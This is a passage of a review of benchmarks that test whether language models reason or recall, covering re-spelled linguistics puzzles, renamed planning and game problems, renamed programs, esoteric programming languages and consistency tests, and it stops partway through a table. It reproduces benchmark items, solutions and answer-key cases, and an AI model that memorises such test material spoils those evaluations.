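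To check whether awkward tokens explained the drop, Khouja and colleagues tested Aya 23 35B, a multilingual model from the company Cohere. They either put a dash between all the letters of the puzzle language or made every character a separate token:

| Spelling | Normal tokens | Dashes between letters | One token per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.7% | 5.1% | 5.3% |
| Re-spelled | 5.0% | 4.5% | 3.5% |

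Neither change helped the model with re-spelled text, so Khouja and colleagues argue that tokenisation alone does not explain the drop. The table supports this less clearly, because with dashes the gap between the two spellings shrinks from 3.7 percentage points to 0.6. This would happen if much of the original spelling's advantage came from having familiar words in familiar tokens, or if the dashes made known words harder to recognise. The altered prompts also produced about nine times as many answers that the scoring program couldn't process, and a model that gets fewer than one question in ten right has little room to show an effect. The experiment does not settle the matter for stronger models.

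### How people did on the same puzzles

People who know none of these languages can't solve the puzzles by recall, so re-spelling should not affect them unless it makes the puzzles harder in some other way. Khouja and colleagues recruited 172 adults who spoke only English and had a university degree. They randomly gave half of them an original problem and the other half a re-spelled one. The six problems came from levels designed for children aged 10 to 14, and participants had up to 45 minutes.

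The average score fell from 21.7% on the original problems to 16.0% on the re-spelled ones, a drop of 5.7 percentage points, or about a quarter of the original score. The evidence for this drop is borderline. One statistical test gave a p-value of 0.041, and a regression that allowed for differences between the problems gave 0.059. The regression's standard error is consistent with a true drop of about 0 to 12 points.

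The participants also found the puzzles very hard. Only half scored above chance, and both groups averaged below chance on a problem in Ligurian, a regional language of Italy. Khouja and colleagues suggest that the re-spelled words looked less natural and discouraged people, who seem to have spent less time on the re-spelled puzzles. Some of the original words may also have helped because they resembled English. A problem in Umbrian, an ancient language of Italy, included the Latin words "populum" and "urbs", which are close to "population" and "urban".

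Khouja and colleagues report that reasoning models' scores dropped about as much as people's on the same six problems. The models' drop on these problems is therefore not evidence that they relied on knowledge. The paper also gives two averages for models as a whole, which probably cover different sets of models. One falls by 8.6 points, from 45% to 37%, and the other by 12.8, from 28% to 15%.

The comparison is less informative about the rest of the benchmark, because the researchers chose languages that Google Translate did not cover or could not help with, and models also have less to recall in such languages. Re-spelling lowered people's scores by about six points, so it is unlikely to explain a 59-point drop in Japanese or Finnish by itself. Models' average on the Ligurian problem fell from 45% to 17%, which hints that they had been drawing on their knowledge of Italian, a closely related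 language that they know well.

But even a huge drop on the re-spelled puzzle would mainly show that the original score overstated the model's reasoning, not that the model cannot reason. A fluent Finnish speaker would find the original Finnish puzzle trivial but would have to work at the re-spelled version, and might get some of it wrong. The difference between the two scores would measure how much knowing Finnish had helped, and would not be evidence that the person reasons badly.

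The re-spelled score is better evidence of how well a model reasons, and it does not look especially low compared with the human score. GPT-5 got 81% on the easiest re-spelled problems, while graduates averaged 16% on re-spelled problems from the two easiest levels. The problems were not the same, and the graduates were beginners who were offered only modest bonuses. Trained Olympiad students would do far better. Still, the scores are evidence against the idea that GPT-5 was only recalling answers.

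Scores of 31% or less at the hardest level do show a real limit for 2025 models. In a small experiment, Khouja and colleagues gave four models expert guidance on how to solve two of the problems, and the models' average score on the re-spelled versions rose from 66% to 76%. This suggests that the models were better at applying the steps than at finding them.

### Do models undo the disguise or learn the language?

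In *Rashid*, GPT-5.1 tried to decipher 150 passages from five disguised languages, but the text it recovered was close to random. Its English translations averaged 36 on chrF, which measures how many short letter sequences a translation shares with a reference, with 100 being a perfect match. GPT-5.1 scored 42 when the prompt presented the language as new and asked for a translation, and 61 when the text was not disguised. Trying to decipher the text didn't help, so GPT-5.1 probably relied on the materials in the prompt to score 42.

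These materials included dictionary entries, three translated examples, and notes on grammar. They helped GPT-5.1 translate into English, but its translations into the disguised language were hardly better than replacing words one by one. An automatic grader still gave about 88% of the English translations the worst possible score. *Rashid* then used Google Translate to supply the meaning of nearly every word, and translations improved again, especially for German. The model seems to have learned the new languages mostly by looking up words, and to have learned much less of their grammar.

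The cipher may have made some of the grammar harder to learn. The one in *Rashid* shuffles vowels at random, which the paper acknowledges can destroy vowel harmony. In its sample of disguised Turkish, e becomes o and i becomes ö, which splits one of the vowel pairs that the Turkish suffix depends on.

Shuffling a language's own letters can also leave clues to its identity. GPT-5.1 often recognized the disguised Polish. Zhang, Aycock and Miyao (2026), in *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning*, found that 87% of the Latin-alphabet languages they studied have a unique set of special letters, such as the ą, ć, ę and ł of Polish. Under a simple shuffle, one model still named between three and nine languages in each run and cited these letters as its reason. *LingOly-TOO* also reuses each language's own letters, so its disguise may have the same weakness.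 Knowing the language could help a model with the grammar, though it would not reveal what the disguised words mean. For example, in the table above, the re-spelling that keeps the pairs also follows the real Turkish rule, with -suz after o.

### What still helps when a model cannot name the language

Zhang and colleagues used a cipher that also replaces the special letters. Their test, from November 2026, is simpler than an Olympiad problem. A model sees sentences in an unnamed language with English translations and answers one question about the language's grammar, such as whether numbers come before or after nouns. The model has to find a rule but not apply it. The correct answers come from Grambank, a database on the grammar of 2,467 languages.

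Given 16 sentence pairs without the cipher, Google's Gemma 4 31B named 64% of the 127 languages that the cipher could disguise. With the cipher, it named none. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B fell from 58% to less than 1%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna from 80% to 4%.

Without the cipher, models hardly used the translations. Zhang and colleagues paired each sentence with the translation of a different one. With up to 128 pairs, this changed the accuracy of Gemma and Qwen by at most 0.6 percentage points. The models still quoted sentence pairs as evidence, and only 3.5% of Gemma's answers mentioned the mismatch. One of its answers said that a phrase from a potato recipe meant "issues" because the two appeared side by side. It still answered the grammar question correctly, presumably because Gemma had learned the language in training. A model's explanation can therefore look like careful reasoning from the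 examples even when its answer didn't come from them.

With the cipher, the examples began to matter. At 128 pairs, shuffling the translations lowered Gemma's score by 5.3 points and Qwen's by 6.1, and both models did better with 128 pairs than with 16. This looks like the reasoning that re-spelling is supposed to bring out. To find out what the models were doing, Zhang and colleagues replaced the English translations with translations into 14 other languages.

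The translations generally helped only when their language followed the same grammatical rule as the disguised language, and made the answers worse when the rules differed. If the models had used the translations to analyse the disguised language, their answers should not have depended on the grammar of the known language. Japanese, for example, puts the verb at the end of the sentence. With Japanese translations, Gemma wrongly classified 74% of the languages whose verbs do not come last as verb-final, compared with 15% without translations. English has the same answer as the disguised language on 62% of the questions, so copying English grammar can easily look like reasoning.

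The same happened with languages the models didn't know. For 24 languages that no model could usually identify, Zhang and colleagues asked about every feature that Grambank records. Always giving the most common answer worldwide would be right 74.8% of the time, and neither Gemma nor Qwen beat that. Some features may not have appeared in the sentences, so even a perfect solver might not reach 100%. But where the most common answer was wrong, adding sentences to the prompt made both models less accurate than giving them only the language's name.

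A score on disguised text may not measure reasoning alone, because blocking one shortcut can leave another open. Olympiad problems are less exposed to the shortcut of copying English word order, since that does not produce the correct suffix. The results also come from two mid-sized open models, and much stronger ones exist.

### A gold-medal score on unseen puzzles

*The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) shows a clear difference between models. It tested them on the five individual problems of the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad while these were still secret. On an automatic score that combines exact matches with chrF, Gemma 4 31B scored 23 and Qwen3.6-27B scored 27 with reasoning switched on, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 75.

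Members of the Olympiad's jury also graded some of the solutions without knowing which model had written them. They used the students' marking schemes, which give points for explaining the rules as well as for correct answers. Opus 4.8 scored 79.5 points, which would have placed it fourth among 255 contestants. The lowest gold-medal score was 70. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 60.5, enough for silver.

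Instead of re-spelling, these problems relied on secrecy, which rules out memorised answers, and on very obscure languages, such as Yélî Dnye from Papua New Guinea and Iquito from the Amazon. A model could still have known something about the languages, so Sánchez and colleagues tested for this with multiple-choice questions. When asked to pick out real words from four options, Opus 4.8 was right 52.5% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Kimi K2.6, an open model from Moonshot AI, got 72.5% and also knew more facts about the languages. But it scored only 45 on the Olympiad problems, far behind Opus 4.8. Knowledge of the languages therefore cannot explain why Opus 4.8 did so well.

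Sánchez and colleagues also removed the languages' names and background information from the problems. Opus 4.8's automatic score fell by 3 points, well within the range of chance. Averaged over seven models, only the Yélî Dnye problem showed a clear effect, a loss of 5.8 points, because "dnye" means "language" and one of the questions needed that word. Removing a name hides a language less well than re-spelling does, though, since a model that knows the language can still recognise its words.

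The jury's comments on the reasoning are more mixed. Students usually build one compact analysis of the whole problem, while the models tended to work question by question. Gemini gave a wrong account of how Yélî Dnye forms its colour terms in its earlier answers, then switched to the correct one when a later question asked about it directly. The set-up may partly explain this, because it asked for a separate explanation for each question. But no model identified "-a-", a short element that marks sentences about the more distant past in Komnzo, another language of Papua New Guinea, although some students did. The models and the students also tended to find the same rules difficult, as one would expect if both were working from the evidence in the problems.

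In 2025, the top score on re-spelled problems was 48%, and Khouja and colleagues concluded that this kind of reasoning remained an open challenge. Opus 4.8's medal-level result is strong evidence that the best models have since improved a great deal. The two scores are not directly comparable, because the problems differ and the jury gave credit for partly correct work that exact-match scoring would have counted as wrong. The result also doesn't show how much Opus 4.8's score would drop if someone re-spelled a puzzle in a language it knows well. Giving it the 2026 problems in both spellings would show whether its small amount of knowledge of those languages helped. Olympiad students would be a better comparison than beginners for judging how much of any drop comes from the strange spelling alone.

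## Can models still reason when familiar names are replaced?

In a linguistics puzzle, the solver has to work out the rules of a language. Other tests give every rule in the prompt and replace only the names, so "stack" might become "greet" or "xk7qp". The model has nothing to decode, because the rules use the new names.

### One problem under two sets of names

Many of these tests use planning problems, which give a starting situation, a goal and a list of allowed actions. The solver has to find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. In Blocksworld, the standard example, the solver rearranges blocks on a table. In the simplified version below, block C is on block A, and the goal is to put A on B.

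```
stack X Y     needs     table X, clear X, clear Y
              adds      on X Y
              removes   table X, clear Y
unstack X Y   needs     on X Y, clear X
              adds      table X, clear Y
              removes   on X Y

start         on C A, table A, table B, clear B, clear C
goal          on A B
solution      unstack C A, then stack A B
```

Here is the same problem with new names:

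```
greet X Y     needs     purple X, quiet X, quiet Y
              adds      owes X Y
              removes   purple X, quiet Y
borrow X Y    needs     owes X Y, quiet X
              adds      purple X, quiet Y
              removes   owes X Y

start         owes C A, purple A, purple B, quiet B, quiet C
goal          owes A B
solution      borrow C A, then greet A B
```

Anyone who has handled blocks can solve the first version without reading the rules, since C has to come off before A can move. In the second, the solver has to work back from the goal. Only "greet" adds "owes", so the last action must be "greet A B". That action requires "quiet A", which is false at the start but becomes true after "borrow C A". The words are also misleading, because borrowing normally creates a debt and here it removes one.

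If a model solves a problem with familiar names but fails when the names are replaced, it may have answered from memorised associations between words like "stack" and "unstack" without ever using the rules. Or it may be able to use the rules but have lost legitimate help from the familiar names, which are easier to keep track of and suggest what to try first. Most people would probably also be slower and less accurate with the replaced names.

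### Family trees without family words

Tang, Zheng and colleagues argued for the first explanation in *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners* (2023). Their main test used artificial family trees of 26 people. The prompt listed basic facts, such as who was whose parent, and rules, such as "the sister of someone's mother is that person's aunt". In the symbolic version, labels like "r1" and "r2" replaced the names of the relations.

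The table shows GPT-4's scores on three tasks. Guessing would give about 50% on the first.

| Task | Family words | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a statement follows (deduction) | 91.1% | 67.6% |
| Writing the rule behind a set of facts (induction) | 53.9% | 8.9% |
| Choosing the facts and rule that explain an observation (abduction) | 69.2% | 44.2% |

GPT-4's high score for deduction came from what it had already learned about family words such as "aunt". In a further test, Tang and colleagues deleted the rules but kept the family words, and GPT-4 scored 90.4%, compared with 90.0% with the rules. The version with family words therefore did not measure whether GPT-4 could follow stated rules. On the symbolic version, which did measure this, GPT-4 did better than chance but not well.

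Replacing names with symbols did not always lower scores. ChatGPT also judged statements about invented facts, such as "The bear likes the dog", where general knowledge is no help. Replacing "the bear" with "e4" and "the dog" with "e5" barely changed its score, from 69.0% to 69.1%. This suggests that symbols lower scores mainly when the model knows something useful about the original names, although these prompts kept ordinary verbs such as "likes".

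Tang and colleagues also swapped the family words, so that "sister" meant mother. They conclude that models do worse with such conflicting names than with symbols. That was true of ChatGPT's deduction, but GPT-4 scored 73.4% with the swapped words and 67.6% with symbols. Another weakness of the comparisons is that the format could change along with the names, because the researchers used either English sentences or logical notation for each version, whichever gave better scores.

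### Mystery Blocksworld

Renaming began as a test of conventional planning programs, which search through possible sequences of actions. Drew McDermott introduced a disguised problem called Mystery at a 1998 planning competition to check that the programs did not depend on knowledge of particular problems. *PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests by Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, applied the idea to language models. Its Mystery Blocksworld replaces the names of actions, facts and objects with misleading words, and a second version uses random strings. A conventional planner treats all versions as the same problem.

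Early language models rarely solved planning problems when familiar names were replaced. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 standard Blocksworld problems, but only one when the names were misleading (a version called Mystery Blocksworld) and none when they were random strings. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported that by September 2024 the best ordinary chatbot model solved 62.6% of the standard problems, but no such model had reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld.

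GPT-4 also received a key for translating the disguised names back. It would have scored about 35% if it had translated every problem correctly and then solved it as usual, but it scored 10%. So GPT-4 had trouble even when the prompt supplied the familiar names, much as models in other tests could do two steps separately but not together.

*Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) reports that a language model trained specifically for planning solved none of the renamed Blocksworld problems and tended to write actions from the original Blocksworld instead of those in the prompt. The model may have recognised the underlying problem, but it still answered in the vocabulary it had learned in training.

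The preview version of o1 was the first model to do reasonably well. Valmeekam and colleagues found that it solved 97.8% of the plain problems, 52.8% with misleading names and 37.3% with random strings. It averaged about 40 seconds on plain problems, 83 with misleading names and 111 with random strings. The random-string prompts also used a formal planning notation instead of English, so the names may not explain the whole difference between 52.8% and 37.3%. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) found a similar drop on delivery problems, from 94% to 52%.

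Even without renaming, o1 solved only 24% of Blocksworld problems that needed at least 20 steps.

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model from Alibaba, the same 40 Blocksworld problems with increasing shares of the names replaced by meaningless ones. It solved 27 with the original names, 19 with half replaced and 16 with all replaced. They attribute the whole drop to the names being harder to interpret. However, a plan also failed if it contained an action name that was not in the renamed problem, so some failures may be copying errors rather than faulty plans.

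The strongest recent models can largely still plan when familiar names are replaced. In La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues' *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), whose results include models from 2026, Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of Mystery Blocksworld problems without a conventional planner. GPT-5.4 solved only 33%, but the replaced names are unlikely to be the main reason. It averaged about 28% across four planning tests, two of them with ordinary names, while the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77%. GPT-5.4 may have been running with little or no reasoning. Another language model graded the plans, and its scores for GPT-5.4 on Mystery Blocksworld varied by 6 percentage points across three gradings of the same plans.

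In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a more demanding test that also included later models. They generated 360 new problems of eight types, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks, and replaced every name with a random string. The models had no tools, and a program checked each plan.

| Model | Solved with original names | Solved with random strings | Loss |
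|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |

The best conventional planner solved 234 problems, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched this even without meaningful names, so the near-zero scores of 2023 and 2024 reflected limits of those models rather than of language models in general.

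### Missing meaning and misleading meaning

Games provide another way to test rule-following. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) used 35 games whose rules were written in a formal logic language. A model received the rules and a sequence of five moves, and had to list every fact that would be true afterwards, which did not require it to play well.

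The researchers replaced the names with random strings of five to eight characters, numbered placeholders such as "term1" and "term2", or ordinary nouns such as "chair" and "forest". The table shows how often each model's final list was completely correct.

| Model | Original names | Random strings | Numbered placeholders | Ordinary nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4% | 64.3% | 58.3% | 52.3% |
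| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1% | 41.1% | 42.7% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38.9% | 7.9% | 8.3% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.3% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

Świechowski and colleagues describe the loss as mild, which is fair for the Gemini models if partly correct lists earn partial credit. By that measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better with random strings than with the original names. But GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, lost most of its ability to produce a fully correct list under every kind of renaming.

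All four models did worst when names were replaced with ordinary nouns. They did best with random strings on the measure that gave partial credit, but on fully correct lists, two models did about as well with placeholders as with random strings. This suggests that losing the original meaning was not the only problem, since all three kinds of renaming remove it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by 9 points with random strings and by another 12 when nouns were used instead.

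When a name is meaningless, the solver has only the rules to work from. A misleading name can also bring in associations that the solver has to ignore. A model could work well without cues and still be easily distracted by false ones, so its score on misleading names can understate how well it follows rules. Placeholders may cause a different problem, since "term17" and "term71" are easy to mix up.

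Świechowski and colleagues attribute the poor results with nouns to conflicting meanings, but they chose the nouns to be neutral, and "chair" does not obviously contradict any rule of chess. Which replacements are harder also differs between studies. GPT-4 did better with swapped family words than with symbols, and the o1 preview did better with misleading names than with random strings. Tang and colleagues avoided random letters as relation names because 2023 models struggled with them. Random strings usually break into several tokens, which may have hindered older models more than Gemini 2.5.

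### Programs with new names

Computer programs make a good test because renaming variables and functions usually doesn't change what a program does. A programmer can rename `total_price` to `x7` throughout and get the same output. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could predict the output of programs with changed names. They replaced the names with numbered placeholders, long runs of look-alike characters, medical terms such as "adrenaline", or misleading names such as `compute_max` for a function that adds.

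The table shows how often models were right on 96 fairly complex solutions to programming-contest problems, averaged over five attempts.

| Model | Original | Placeholders | Look-alikes | Medical terms | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 75.5% | 68.7% | 72.1% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3% | 94.5% | 88.4% | 89.7% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3% | 98.6% | 91.8% | 98.6% | 97.2% |
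| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2% | 65.3% | 56.4% | 63.9% | 75.5% |

In these programs, look-alike names hurt performance the most, while misleading names had almost no effect on GPT-4o. The original names were typically about two characters long, such as "n" or "s", so replacing them removed little meaning. Much of the drop probably comes from the difficulty of keeping track of similar names, which is weak evidence about whether the model understood the program.

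Le and colleagues suggest another cause, that familiar names help a model recall programs and outputs from its training data. They tested this by running the programs on new inputs that gave different outputs. With the original names, GPT-4o still gave the output for the original input 13 times. That fell to 5 with look-alike names and 2 with misleading ones. Llama 4 Maverick's count fell from 9 to 5 and 3, respectively.

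This is direct evidence that names can trigger recall, but recall can't explain every loss of accuracy. DeepSeek V3 never gave an old output for these programs, yet its accuracy fell from 99% to 92% with look-alike names.

Names matter more when a model has to say what a program is for. GPT-4o correctly described one program as a Minesweeper game, but after the names were replaced, it only described the code line by line. Its score for summarising a set of programs with long, descriptive names fell from 87% to 59%, while its score on the contest programs fell only from 73% to 70%.

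The larger drop is weak evidence of poor reasoning, because the purpose of code is often unclear without meaningful names. A line that multiplies a number by 1.2 could add tax to a price or a tip to a bill, and a good programmer would use the names to tell which. An accurate description of what the renamed code does could therefore lose marks for leaving out a purpose that nobody could be sure of.

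### A new language changes more than names

Sharma and Chopra (2026) went further in *EsoLang-Bench* and had models write programs in five rarely used languages. Programmers invented these "esoteric" languages largely as jokes or challenges. Whitespace programs, for example, consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs look like the dialogue of a play. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, has about 685,000 projects labelled as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare.

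Leading models score 85–95% on standard coding tests, but the five that Sharma and Chopra tested scored 0–11% in the esoteric languages. The standard tests contain different problems, so a better comparison is with the same 80 problems in Python or JavaScript, all of which the top models solved. In the direct tests in the esoteric languages, no model solved a problem above the easiest of four levels, even though the prompt included documentation for the language. Adding three worked examples raised the average by only 0.8 percentage points.

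It would be a mistake to treat this as a larger version of the renaming effect. If someone renamed every command in Python, a programmer could write the same program as before, with each word replaced. Brainfuck has only eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and raise or lower the number in the current one. It has no named variables and no command for adding two numbers. Where a Python programmer writes `a + b`, a Brainfuck programmer might write:

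```
[->+<]
```

This repeats four steps until the current cell reaches zero: subtract 1, move right, add 1, move back left. Multiplying, sorting, or printing a number such as 137 takes much more code, and the programmer has to remember what every cell contains. Someone fluent in Python would also find this hard. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that the languages are difficult by design, so the gap between 100% and 11% reflects both the languages' unfamiliarity and their greater difficulty.

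Later results show that scores depended heavily on the test conditions. In Sharma, Thorat and Chopra's *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026), models could edit files, run their programs as often as they liked and submit up to three answers per problem. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, which had previously scored at most 11%, solved 99.7% of the problems in four of the languages. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 87%, but Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 solved only 11%.

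The two strongest models often avoided writing the esoteric languages directly. They wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code, which let them name memory cells and reuse working pieces. In one case, after a Brainfuck program that Opus 4.6 had written directly failed, the model wrote a Python generator whose output was 13 times as long and passed every test. When the researchers banned this method, the number of Brainfuck problems Opus 4.6 solved fell from 64 out of 80 to 27, and GPT-5.4's fell from 79 to 29.

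Even 29 out of 80 is far above GPT-5.4's best score of 5 in the first study, so being able to test and correct its code helped a lot. As their Python scores show, the models already knew how to solve the problems, but they lacked a reliable way to express the solutions. Advice alone did not give weaker models that ability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without a written description of the strategy, but 64 when it also received a small library of Python code for generating Brainfuck.

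### Memorised associations or lost cues?

Memorised associations are the better explanation when a model contradicts the prompt. The planner that wrote Blocksworld actions under a different set of names did this, and so did GPT-4o when it gave an old output for a new input. Świechowski and colleagues found another example in the game "farmers", whose rules never say that players lose the goods they hold when they buy or grow a different kind. The Gemini models assumed that players lose them. Gemini 2.5 Pro could point out the missing rules when the researchers asked whether the description had mistakes, but it still filled them in when it was supposed to follow the rules as written.

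The loss of familiar cues is the better explanation when a model still solves most problems but uses more reasoning tokens or makes more errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro used far more reasoning tokens on Corrêa and colleagues' renamed problems, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536. In the games, replacing names with placeholders lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 9 points after one move and 18 after ten. A slightly higher error rate at each move would produce this pattern. If the model could not follow the rules at all without familiar names, it should have failed from the first move.

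A strong model might also recognise a familiar problem despite the new names and then use what it remembers. Corrêa and colleagues checked Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning and found that it consistently recognised four of the eight types of problem from their structure and never recognised the other four. If its success depended on recognition, its score should have fallen much more on the second group. With the names replaced, the number of problems it solved fell from 104 to 97 on the types it recognised and from 141 to 134 on those it did not. The model may have recognised more than its written reasoning shows, but these equal drops are still good evidence that it could plan from the rules alone.

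The two explanations therefore fit different models. The ordinary chatbot models of 2023 and 2024 scored close to zero on Mystery Blocksworld, which is strong evidence that they relied heavily on familiar wording. Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss of 6% looks more like the result of the added difficulty of working without helpful names. Either explanation could account for GPT-5's loss of 26%. Letting GPT-5 reason longer on the renamed problems would help show which one is right, because extra reasoning can make up for a missing cue but not for an inability to use the rules.

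## How consistent are models when the same request changes form?

Renaming tests usually compare a familiar version of a problem with a single disguised version. But a model that handles one disguise may fail on another. A model is robust if it gives the same correct response to every equivalent form of a request.

### Average and worst-case scores

Suppose two models answer four questions, each in four equivalent forms:

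| Question | Forms that model A gets right | Forms that model B gets right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 2 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 3 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 4 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Average score | 75% | 75% |
| Questions right in every form | 75% | 0% |

Both models have the same average, but model A can answer three of the questions in every form, while model B can't be relied on for any. The last row is a worst-case score, based on the form of each question that the model handles worst.

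Khouja and colleagues calculated such a score for their re-spelled linguistics puzzles. Many of the questions have several parts, so they took each model's lowest score among the re-spellings of a question and averaged these minimums over the benchmark. GPT-5 was the best model by this measure too, but its score was only 0.29, compared with its average of 0.48.

Some of that drop comes from ordinary variation between attempts rather than from the spelling. If a model has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly in any spelling, it will get all six spellings right only 53% of the time, even if no spelling is harder than another. Some of the reasoning that Khouja and colleagues read seemed to vary in this way, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes repeating an analysis of the same re-spelling and reaching a different conclusion. Giving a model one spelling six times and taking its lowest score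 would show how much of the drop comes from this variation.

### Easy questions, asked again and again

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) combines repeated attempts with varied questions. It contains 544 questions that most people find easy, in 136 families of four. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

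The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes a stricter score, which counts a family of four questions only if the model answers each one correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 85.8% on that score. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 got 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models got 18.6%.

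Astra's mistakes must have clustered in a few families. It got 97.8% of single answers right, and if each answer had the same independent chance of being wrong, it would have completed only about 70% of the families, but it completed far more. Yet all five leading models could solve every family when one success in four attempts was enough, so they seem able to answer the questions they sometimes miss, but not reliably.

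People's mistakes cluster too. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave people and language models everyday reasoning problems and changed single words so that the correct answer changed. The same changes tended to cause errors in both, and people who got a question wrong the first time were much more likely to get it wrong again.

Humanity's First Exam is only indirect evidence about encoded prompts. The questions in a family share the same underlying logic but can have different answers, so they aren't equivalent forms of one request. Kelly and colleagues also attribute 73% of wrong answers to visual perception, which leaves at most 27% for the text-only questions, although these make up 42% of the exam by the counts in Rojas (2026), *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. Models are therefore probably more consistent on text than the overall scores suggest.

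Kelly and colleagues started each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four attempts, so the exam overstates how often models fail at easy questions in general. It also doesn't show that people would be more consistent. Faisal reports that the human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the leading models.

### Rewriting the logic of a question

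Borah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover*, came closer to testing equivalent requests. Their benchmark, LogiQAte, has 1,108 questions of four kinds, each meant to keep its answer when rewritten:

- Logic questions restate their premises, for example by adding double negatives.
- Family puzzles replace a direct relationship with a roundabout one, so a brother might become a "sister-in-law's husband".
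- Number series replace digits with planet names or long codes, and the prompt includes the key.
- Direction puzzles add detours that cancel out, such as 6 km north and later 6 km south.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after rewriting, for prompts without solved examples. The family scores are for the more roundabout of two versions.

| Task | GPT-5 | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
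|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 98 → 56 | 92 → 68 | 78 → 68 | 86 → 74 |
| Family | 52 → 45 | 69 → 41 | 51 → 19 | 57 → 27 |
| Number series | 77 → 60 | 60 → 57 | 15 → 2 | 24 → 4 |
| Directions | 64 → 44 | 62 → 45 | 52 → 41 | 29 → 14 |

Borah and colleagues report each drop as a percentage of the original score. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost an average of about 41% to 49% across the tasks, depending on the prompt style. GPT-5 lost 19% to 27%, and o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, lost 21% to 23%. This method gives great weight to tasks where a model's original score was low. For example, Gemini's fall from 15% to 2% on number series is only 13 percentage points, but it counts as an 87% drop.

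Two computer science students independently checked that the rewritten questions kept their answers. Their agreement was at least 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For the logic questions, the theorem-proving program Prover9 also checked simplified versions of the premises, but it did so before the researchers disguised them. Two human evaluators averaged up to 99% on the questions. Borah and colleagues conclude that models parse questions "without deep understanding".

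However, some of the rewritten questions do not mean the same as the originals. In one original logic question, any game that sells more than a million copies goes on a Top 10 list. *The Legend of Zelda* sold more than a million, so it must be on the list. The rewritten premise makes such sales "a necessity" for being on the list, so a game could sell more than a million copies and still be left off. GPT-5 gave this reason when it answered that the conclusion did not follow. Borah and colleagues marked the answer wrong and attributed the error to the model reversing the implication, but the rewritten premise had already reversed it.

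A family puzzle has a similar fault. In the original, V points to a boy and calls him "the son of only son of my grandfather", which makes him V's brother. The new version replaces "my grandfather" with "my great-grandfather's only grandson". If that grandson is V's father and V is male, then the only son is V and the boy is V's son. GPT-5 gave this answer, but the answer key still had "brother".

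These are two of the four GPT-5 mistakes that Borah and colleagues chose to illustrate, so the true drops are probably smaller than the reported ones. Faulty rewriting might also explain why GPT-5, the best model on the original logic questions, was the worst on the rewritten ones, behind even GPT-4o. A model that reads a faulty premise exactly would lose marks that a less careful model could keep.

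One of the other mistakes looks genuine. GPT-5 decoded the disguised digits in a number series, worked out the pattern and found the missing number it had been asked for, 31. It then answered 141, the number that would come after the end of the series.

### Extra clues and distractions

Even a correct rewrite can make a question harder. LogiQAte's detours lead to the same place as the original route, but the model has to keep track of more turns. A lower score on such a question may come from small errors at each step rather than from dependence on familiar wording.

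The same problem is more serious with factual questions. *ObfusQAte* (Ghosh, Borah and colleagues, 2025) used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to disguise trivia questions in three ways, and seven students checked and corrected the results. The first disguise replaces names with indirect descriptions, so the telephone becomes "the ability to converse audibly across long distances". The second adds plausible wrong answers, such as Thomas Edison and Nikola Tesla, and the third surrounds the question with background detail.

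The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 answered a smaller sample of the questions.

| Model | Plain question | Indirect names | Wrong answers added | Background added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
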